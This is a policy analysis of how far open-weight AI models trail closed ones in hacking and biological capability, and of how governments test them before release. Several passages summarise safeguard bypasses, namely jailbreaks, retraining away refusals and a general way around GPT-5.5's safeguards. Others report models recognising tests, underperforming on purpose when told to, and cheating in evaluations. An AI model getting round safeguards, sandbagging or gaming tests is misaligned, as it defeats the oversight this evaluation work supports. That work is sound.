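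Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 45% after one completion in ten, and from about 7% to 65% after three. These ranges overlap widely, so the completions alone do not prove that Mythos was more reliable. The average number of steps also reflects the failed attempts, and Mythos was clearly ahead on that measure, with 22 steps compared with 17.

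A model's reliability matters more when the target can detect failed attempts. With a success rate of 10%, an attacker needs ten attempts on average, and with 30% just over three. A full-length attempt cost UK AISI roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, so ten attempts would cost about $850. Many criminals could afford that if nobody noticed the failures. On a network with working alarms, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and end the attack.

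A model with a low score can also improve after release. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which summarises two years of testing, found that the best outside "scaffolds", programs that give a model tools and organise its work, reliably made models better at software tasks. Once the weights are public, anyone can try to improve the model with scaffolds or further training.

### Developers' own declarations

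Developers also test their own models and announce when one crosses a danger threshold they have set. OpenAI's rules, called the Preparedness Framework, include the levels High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, but below Critical in cybersecurity. The two stronger models could find software flaws and produce parts of an attack, but in testing they could not carry out a complete attack on a strongly defended target without help.

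Less than two months later, OpenAI put a model at the higher level. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) reported on 4 September that Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. If open-weight models trail Astra by UK AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model with comparable hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027. With the shorter lag on The Last Ones, the first signs of that ability would appear in December 2026.

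Outsiders cannot easily tell what a declaration means. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened one. OpenAI had cited a similar limitation as its reason for keeping GPT-5.6 below Critical. OpenAI may have had stronger results of its own for Astra, or the two organisations may define "hardened" differently. A government that wants to use such a declaration as a trigger should ask for the underlying test results.

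Declaring a model dangerous can advertise its capability, but it can also bring restrictions on sales. Developers therefore have reasons both to overstate and to understate the danger, and independent tests are a useful check on both.

The declarations also cover closed models with their safeguards in place. OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risks of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes monitoring everything the model does during a task. A government can therefore use a declaration as evidence of what an open-weight model with the same abilities could do, but not as evidence that releasing that model would be safe. Safeguards are hard to verify even for closed models. Digital Watch reports that UK AISI's experts found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that a configuration problem then prevented the institute from checking OpenAI's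 final fix.

### Where the forecast can fail

Once models pass everything in a test, it can no longer show when capabilities improve. Besides The Last Ones, UK AISI uses a set of narrow tasks that each test a single skill. Mythos Preview completed the six longest of these on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate how long a task they could handle. Astra scored 100% on Irregular's simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the best closed models all score 100%, evaluators cannot tell when a more capable one appears. An open-weight model that later scores 100% will also seem as capable as the closed models, even if it is much less capable.

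Harder tests can make results informative again. UK AISI is developing simulated networks with active monitoring and people or programs that respond to the attack. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) also call for active defenders, but warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

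Tests can also detect a capability later than it first appeared. UK AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with more than 100 million tokens, so tests with more tokens might have revealed some abilities earlier. Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that people disagreed over whether Mythos was better than GPT-5.5 partly because some evaluators had tested an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while others had tested a much stronger one.

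A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but found no evidence that they did so unprompted. It covers models released up to October 2025, so it does not settle the question for Mythos or Astra. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent inside a closed test environment identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures. A model that can do this might be able to tell a test from real use, but that does not show that it would underperform on purpose. Scores can also be too high if a model takes a forbidden shortcut. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff review the records of its published tests by hand for this reason.

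Some results never become public. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which makes its findings harder for others to check. Its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, and a developer that does not invite outside testers can keep a dangerous capability secret until launch or later.

Open-weight models may catch up on one capability long before another. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, in a test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. The leading closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the gap may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If so, closed models' refusals to write attacks may be slowing their imitators, which have fewer such answers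 to copy. UK AISI cautioned that its gap estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5. It also warned against applying its cyber results to other fields, so a government worried about biological weapons needs separate tests and dates.

### Access before launch

Governments can get more notice by testing closed models before launch. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview before deployment, which helps explain why its findings appeared within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. In late 2024, UK AISI and its US counterpart also tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment.

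If a developer has a working model two months before launch and evaluators need one month to test it, giving them access immediately rather than at launch lets the government learn the result a month before launch instead of a month after. On The Last Ones, with those two extra months, a government that needs three months to respond would have had a usable lead of more than two months instead of one to three weeks. The government can also start preparing as soon as it receives a confidential result, without waiting for the developer or the evaluators to publish it.

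A drawback of early access is that the model may still be improving. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as the first version and finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that the first version had failed to complete. If an unfinished model fails a test, evaluators need to repeat the test on the version the developer will release. If it passes, the government can start its response at once, because later versions are likely to be at least as capable.

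## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Recent estimates of the capability gap range from two to ten months. A government that needs four months to test a closed model and respond would have ample time if the gap were ten months, but too little time if it were two. Much of the variation comes from how researchers calculate the gap and which tests they use.

### How to compute a gap in months

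The simplest method is matching. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it as a subtraction:

**gap = D − T**

*D* is the date an open-weight model came out, and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a general measure from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The first closed model to reach 51 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier, so the gap is 3.4 months. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, but matching does not count gains closed models made after they first reached the open-weight model's score.

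The other method is to draw a trend line through the scores of the best closed models and find the date when the line passed the open-weight model's score. This method needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress. Percentages are a poor choice because moving from 94% to 99% on a test is usually much harder than moving from 44% to 49%.

CAISI takes its scale from research on school exams. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. From the record of which model solved which task, it estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, using the assumption that a model solves a task with probability

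**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))**

CAISI then converts ability into points, so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 200 points higher solves it about 76% of the time (about 3.2 to 1), and a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time (10 to 1). The method gives each model a single number, so it cannot show that a model is strong at mathematics and weak at hacking unless CAISI fits a separate scale for each field.

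Dividing the gap in points by the frontier's rate of improvement gives the gap in time. With invented figures, a model 200 points behind a frontier that rises 300 points a year trails by two-thirds of a year, or 8 months. If the frontier speeds up to 600 points a year and the gap widens to 300 points, the lag falls to 6 months even though the difference in ability has grown by half.

The two methods can give different gaps for the same model. Suppose the best closed model scored 780 on 1 June, the next scored 900 on 1 October, and an open-weight model scoring 800 came out on 1 February. Matching uses the October model, the first closed model to score at least 800, and gives a gap of 4 months. A straight line between the two closed models reaches 800 in late June, which gives a gap of more than 7 months. Matching is based on models people could use, and it tends to give the shorter gap.

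### The main estimates

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index of general capability. In October 2025 it found that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of 3 months, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026 it put the average since January at 4 months, or 8 points, and compared the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models about eight months apart, so a four-month lag can correspond to a capability gap that took OpenAI about eight months to cover.

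CAISI estimated a longer lag the same month, in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On nine benchmarks covering five fields, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, released roughly eight months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the frontier had risen about 460 points in eight months. At that rate, 28 points correspond to about two weeks, so random error in DeepSeek's score cannot explain why CAISI's estimate is twice Epoch AI's.

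UK AISI put the gap in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured on open-weight models from January to September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), also from July, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier in cybersecurity.

More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, at a level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months before. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a gap of about 7 months on a test of understanding photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. For the most recent estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) matched models on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, the best open-weight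 model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached the level Claude Fable 5.1 was at 93 days earlier.

| Published | Source | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
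| July 2026 | CAISI | General capability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The table does not show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. UK AISI's figure fell between 2025 and 2026 while Epoch AI's rose by a month, and the two measure different skills. UK AISI's newer range is also based on only two open-weight models.

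CAISI's trend lines compare American models with Chinese ones. Until now this has been nearly the same as comparing closed models with open-weight ones, because the best Chinese models have mostly been open-weight. That may change. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only as a hosted service.

### Why the estimates differ

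Comparing estimates for the same model removes one source of confusion, because any remaining difference must come from the method. Two models have several estimates each:

| Tests | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection | | 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months | |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | 4 months | |
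| CAISI, all fields | 6 months | 8 months |
| UK AISI, long simulated attack | just under 7 months | 7 months or more |

The measured gap depends most on the choice of tasks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On benchmarks that CAISI fixed before seeing any results, V4 Pro was six months further behind. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so an index made of such contests would show almost no gap. But on PortBench, which requires rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

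PortBench is also private. Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, by accident or on purpose, which inflates their models' scores. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Secrecy is only part of the explanation, though, because V4 Pro also did badly on a public set of 285 hard hacking puzzles, where CAISI estimated its score at 32% against 71% for GPT-5.5. Unlike the mathematics contests, these puzzles are still hard enough to separate the models.

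The limit on tokens per attempt can also change a score substantially. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to measure how long a hacking task a model can handle, judged by the time the task takes a person. GPT-5.3-Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with a limit of ten million. The length of task that models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the higher limit equaled about ten months of progress, more than most estimates of the whole gap between open and closed models. The study estimated that open-weight models were 5.7 months behind, which means they could handle tasks about half as long.

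Comparisons can still be reliable if all the models get the same token budget. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks, then repeated the comparison with 50 million and a larger set of tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts, however, depending on the model. At the developers' list prices, an attempt at UK AISI's long attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Where failures go unnoticed, the gap between the models at equal spending may be smaller than the gap in their scores.

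Results also depend on how hard evaluators try to get a model's best performance. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower. UK AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, so the real gap may be a little shorter than it reported.

The last difference is that Raschka counts the lag from the first closed model that the public could use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Public dates therefore understate the time available to a government that tests closed models before launch.

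The lag should be measured to the date an open-weight model's weights are published, which can be well after its launch. Raschka puts Kimi K3's lag at 95 days, counting to the release of its weights. Counting to its launch on 16 July would give 84 days, if Moonshot met its 27 July deadline for publishing the weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that RedMonk, a firm of technology analysts, found that developers now take longer to publish weights after announcing a model, and that their reasons are shifting from safety checks to business. The delay is useful to governments, which can test an existing model before anyone can download it.

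### Short tasks and long attacks

UK AISI's range of 4 to 7 months combines two separate results. The lower end comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as breaking a code or taking a program apart to see how it works. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. If it had learned only the easy material, it would have fallen behind on the expert tasks.

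The upper end of the range comes from long simulated attacks that require a model to link many steps. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on this test is therefore at least seven months and probably longer, although the published range stops at seven.

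UK AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer of them. It also cannot tell from a stalled attempt whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. A model that loses track of its plans may improve quickly if someone gives it a better program for organising its work.

In *Import AI 465*, Clark takes the wider gap on long attacks as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but handle unfamiliar situations less well than closed ones. He also suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose models compete with open-weight ones, but the wider gap appears in UK AISI's own data.

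*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found a similar pattern with different tests. Irregular ran Kimi K3 on its own machines through three sets of tasks. The model did well on the first, which consists of bounded technical problems. The second, CyScenarioBench, consists of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it at the end of 2025, and closed models first succeeded in early 2026. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular tested that solved any of it. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, had solved none. If "early 2026" means January to March, the gap on this measure was about four to seven months, the same as UK AISI's range.

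Kimi K3 also solved nothing in the third set, FrontierCyber, which requires finding new security flaws in real software. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to reliability over long stretches of work than to knowledge of security. As on The Last Ones, models succeed for the first time before they succeed regularly, so a government has to decide which of the two it is worried about.

### Does copying narrow the gap?

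A developer can catch up faster by distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. This is faster because the model learns from worked solutions that the developer did not have to discover. People disagree about how much of the recent catching up happened this way.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, using millions of exchanges with American models. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder. The White House then hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Tom's Hardware notes that several of China's leading AI companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

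Anthropic can see suspicious traffic on its own servers, but outsiders cannot verify its count. It also has a commercial interest in the accusation, because cheaper open-weight models undercut its own. The timing makes the accusation about Fable harder to support. By Raschka's figures, Fable 5 became public on 9 June, only 37 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and Anthropic had shut it off for about two of those weeks under the US order. If Moonshot used Fable's answers, it probably did so in the last stage of training. The wider accusation does not have this problem because it also covers earlier models.

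The other public evidence is indirect. Kimi K3 is weaker at writing cyberattacks than at general tasks, which fits The Decoder's suggestion that it learned from models that refuse to write them. If that were the main cause, open-weight models should trail further in cybersecurity than in general ability. Epoch AI's figures fit this prediction, with a lag of 4 months in general ability and 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity, although they come from different dates and models. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 do not fit it, with a lag of 6 months overall and only 4 months in cybersecurity. A company could also produce Kimi K3's results without learning from other models, by training its model more on programming than on hacking.

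Distillation has probably helped at least some developers, but nobody has shown publicly how many months it saves them. The size of the effect matters because a government or a closed developer could reduce it. A model that only vetted partners can use is hard to copy, so open-weight models may take longer to match it. Complaints about copying currently rest on the closed developers' terms of service, since it is unclear whether copyright covers model outputs. Those terms are hard to enforce abroad.

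Tom's Hardware suggested in November that the gap might widen to as much as nine months, as Anthropic strengthened its defences against copying and the United States closed loopholes that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out that month, trailed by only 64 days at release on Raschka's index. The new measures may have come too late to affect its training, so later models will be a better test of this projection.

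### What the gap can signal

Adding the gap to the date of a closed model's result gives an estimate of when an open-weight model will match it. By UK AISI's range, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027. Barry's estimate of a 6 to 7 month gap would narrow that to March or April, but it is based on only one open-weight model on one index.

Even a correct average is a poor guide to the gap on a single date, because progress comes in jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. The gap grows by a day every day between releases, then shrinks at once when a new model is released. An average over the whole period therefore overstates the warning time, which ends on the day of release, when the gap is shortest.

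A single open-weight release can also catch up, or nearly catch up, with closed models of very different ages, so estimates of its lag can vary widely. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the WeirdML benchmark, found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the first to do so. Raschka puts the same model just 71 days behind. Both estimates can be true, because Llama surpassed GPT-4 and came close to much newer closed models. A government that expected open-weight models to take as long to match GPT-4's successors as they took to match GPT-4 would have been badly wrong.

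The lags Raschka gives for major releases vary widely:

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The lags average 107 days. Amazon Ergo raises the average but would have given a government no extra time, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed its score four weeks earlier. Without Ergo, the average is 90 days. A government that needs one month to measure a capability and three to respond, or about 120 days, would have been in time only for DeepSeek-R1, with about ten days to spare. These are lags in general ability, and the lag on a particular dangerous skill may be longer. But the shortest recent gap is a safer basis for planning than the average, because being late once leaves the weights permanently public.

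A gap in months also doesn't measure how dangerous open-weight models are. If closed models could do nothing harmful, an open-weight model one week behind them would be harmless too. If closed models are improving fast, open-weight models become more dangerous even when the gap stays the same. GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, yet Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that it could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A widening gap would be a poor reason to relax, since the open-weight models available to attackers would still be improving.

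A threshold such as "act when the gap falls below four months" would therefore be a bad trigger for restricting a model, but a reasonable one for changing how a government gets its warnings. Once the shortest recent gap is less than the time needed to test and respond, results from launched closed models arrive too late to rely on. The government then has to test closed models before launch, prepare its measures in advance, or examine each open-weight model before its developer publishes the weights.

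## Dangerous-capability tests of open-weight models

Testing an open-weight model directly avoids guessing its abilities from those of closed models. But the model that evaluators download may be much less dangerous than what other people could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested their company's gpt-oss-120b on questions about creating biological threats. The version released in August 2025 scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it further, it scored higher than their estimate for human experts.

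### Why refusals count for little

Developers often publish the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. This figure is useful for a closed model, because attackers have to get past the refusals every time, but for an open-weight model it applies only to people who leave the weights unchanged.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals. The American models tested answered 8%. This difference matters much less for deciding whether to publish a model's weights than for a business choosing a chatbot, because anyone who has the weights can remove the protection by retraining the model.

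Refusals can also fail to stop dangerous work in an unaltered model. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026, the model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, but it never refused any of ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software flaws. These tasks contained no openly malicious wording, and security professionals do similar work legitimately. CAISI noted that its tests measure how easily people can misuse the model through prompts alone, so they set only a lower bound on the danger. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts.

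Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never past those of the protected Claude models. Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits from this comparison. A second finding does not depend on the comparison. The researchers altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals, and the model kept most of its normal abilities, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

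### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

In worst-case fine-tuning, evaluators try to make a model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss, assuming an attacker with technical expertise, specialised training data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to succeed at its training tasks. One version was trained only to stop refusing requests, while others were also trained in biology or hacking. The researchers kept all of these weights private.

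OpenAI compared gpt-oss's results with those of its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its High danger level. This showed how close gpt-oss came to that level. To estimate the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also compared it with three open-weight models that people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it on specialist material. They then ran four main tests. One, TroubleshootingBench, measures how well a model can identify what went wrong in laboratory procedures that scientists with doctorates had used themselves. The scientists chose procedures that are not available online, so a model is less likely to have memorised the answers.

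The retrained gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models on TroubleshootingBench and was roughly level with the best of them on the other three tests. It scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions, despite extra training for that task. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

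The extra training made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. The researchers used 264 puzzles in which a solver must break into a system to find hidden text. On a separate set of professional-level puzzles, the model's improvement was within the margin of error, and it remained behind o3. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

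Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public, and that the marginal risk was small. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### How far to trust the study

The study may have underestimated the worst case. It acknowledges that its training data were limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. It gave the model only basic tools and did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker who improved on any of these points might get more capability from the same weights.

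The comparison with other open-weight models is biased in the opposite direction. The researchers retrained only gpt-oss, so they compared its worst case with the other models' ordinary performance, which probably overstated its advantage. The conclusion that the marginal risk was small is therefore firmer than the estimate of gpt-oss's maximum capabilities.

The comparison with o3 is only partly reassuring, because a model about as capable as o3 may not have been far below the level that OpenAI classes as High in biological and chemical risk. In July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI had begun treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it wanted to release the model. Its own staff did the retraining, although outside reviewers, including SecureBio and the research non-profit METR, gave feedback on the study.

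*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) criticises evaluators for routinely leaving their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes that they specify in advance an attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Wallace and colleagues did more of this than most, so readers can see the limits of their result. Their scenario excludes a state that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars, although such a state might also be able to build its own model and have less need for gpt-oss.

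Other developers also test models before release. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that a programming model posed no severe risks beyond those already present, and gives this as the reason for releasing it with open weights.

Only the developer has the weights before publication, so a government that wants worst-case results by then must either get the weights early or supervise the developer in running the tests. Without the weights, outside evaluators usually have to test the model as its developer serves it. UK AISI and CAISI had to test Kimi K3 this way in July 2026.

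### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the most capable hacking model already available to download. To measure what Kimi K3 would add, they tested both models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running code of its choice on the target.

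In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters for this test but left every model's built-in refusals in place and did not retrain any of them. The result therefore reflects GLM-5.2 as released, and the model might have scored higher in a worst-case test.

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched it as a hosted service. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2's score differs slightly from the one in CAISI's separate report, so comparing models within one round of tests is safer than comparing them across reports.

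Kimi K3 did not exploit any of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice, while the leading closed models did so on 20 on average. Kimi K3 still scored 32% because the test gives partial credit for incomplete attacks. Its failure to complete any attack is good evidence that it was well behind the leaders, but doesn't prove that it could never succeed. A model with a 5% chance of success on each flaw would fail on all 41 about 12% of the time.

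The result on the simulated company network was more worrying. Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. The two results are compatible, because an attacker can move through a poorly defended network without breaking a modern browser. Governments should give more weight to the network result if they are worried about extortion of small companies, and to ExploitBench if they are worried about attacks on widely used software.

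Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either task, even though the evaluators were using Moonshot's hosted version.

UK AISI and CAISI described their findings on Kimi K3 as preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of tests, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone. They did not test its biological capabilities or retrain it. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were public. On 23 July, officials knew that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any open-weight model already available and much worse than the best closed ones, but not how much it would improve with further training.

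### When government results arrived

CAISI normally starts testing a model after its weights are published. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, which no outsider could have done before release. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, also came out after the weights were public. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% on one set of hacking tasks, below the 49.5% of gpt-oss, which had already been available to download for three months. On a second set, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and gpt-oss 42.2%, so its release may still have added some risk.

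Other governments test these models too. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. The table shows how many days after the weights each result was published, so a negative number means the result was published before the weights.

| Model | Tester | Weights public | Result published | Days |
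|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | CAISI | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 242 to 272 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 1 to 30 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | 16 June 2026 | July 2026 | 15 to 45 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 or later | 31 or more |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | −4 |
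| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | About 28 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | About 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | About 28 August 2026 | 30 October 2026 | About 63 |

CAISI (2026) says it completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after release, but the full report quotes a stock market value from 17 July. On either date, the assessment came too late to influence the publication of the weights.

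Kimi K3 is the only model in the table with a test result published before its weights. This was possible because Moonshot offered the hosted version 11 days before publishing the weights. The model's Hugging Face page displayed a countdown to 27 July (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3*, 2026), and the company kept to that date (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). UK AISI and CAISI published their result seven days after the hosted launch, which left four days to act on it before the weights were released.

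Those four days were enough time to warn defenders or ask Moonshot for a delay, but far too little for a government to put a new legal measure into force. Neither the British nor the American government had direct authority over Moonshot. If Moonshot had waited 60 days instead of 11, the same test would have left 53 days, and the evaluators could have used some of them to run the tests they had to leave out.

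Delaying the release of a model's weights does not guarantee an early assessment. As Axios reported on 14 August, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, but CAISI published its assessment about 20 days after the weights came out. A delay helps outside evaluators only if the developer lets them use the model during it. Moonshot again launched a hosted version first with Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised the weights by 4 November, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Governments could make this practice a rule by asking developers to give evaluators access for a fixed period before releasing any powerful model's weights.

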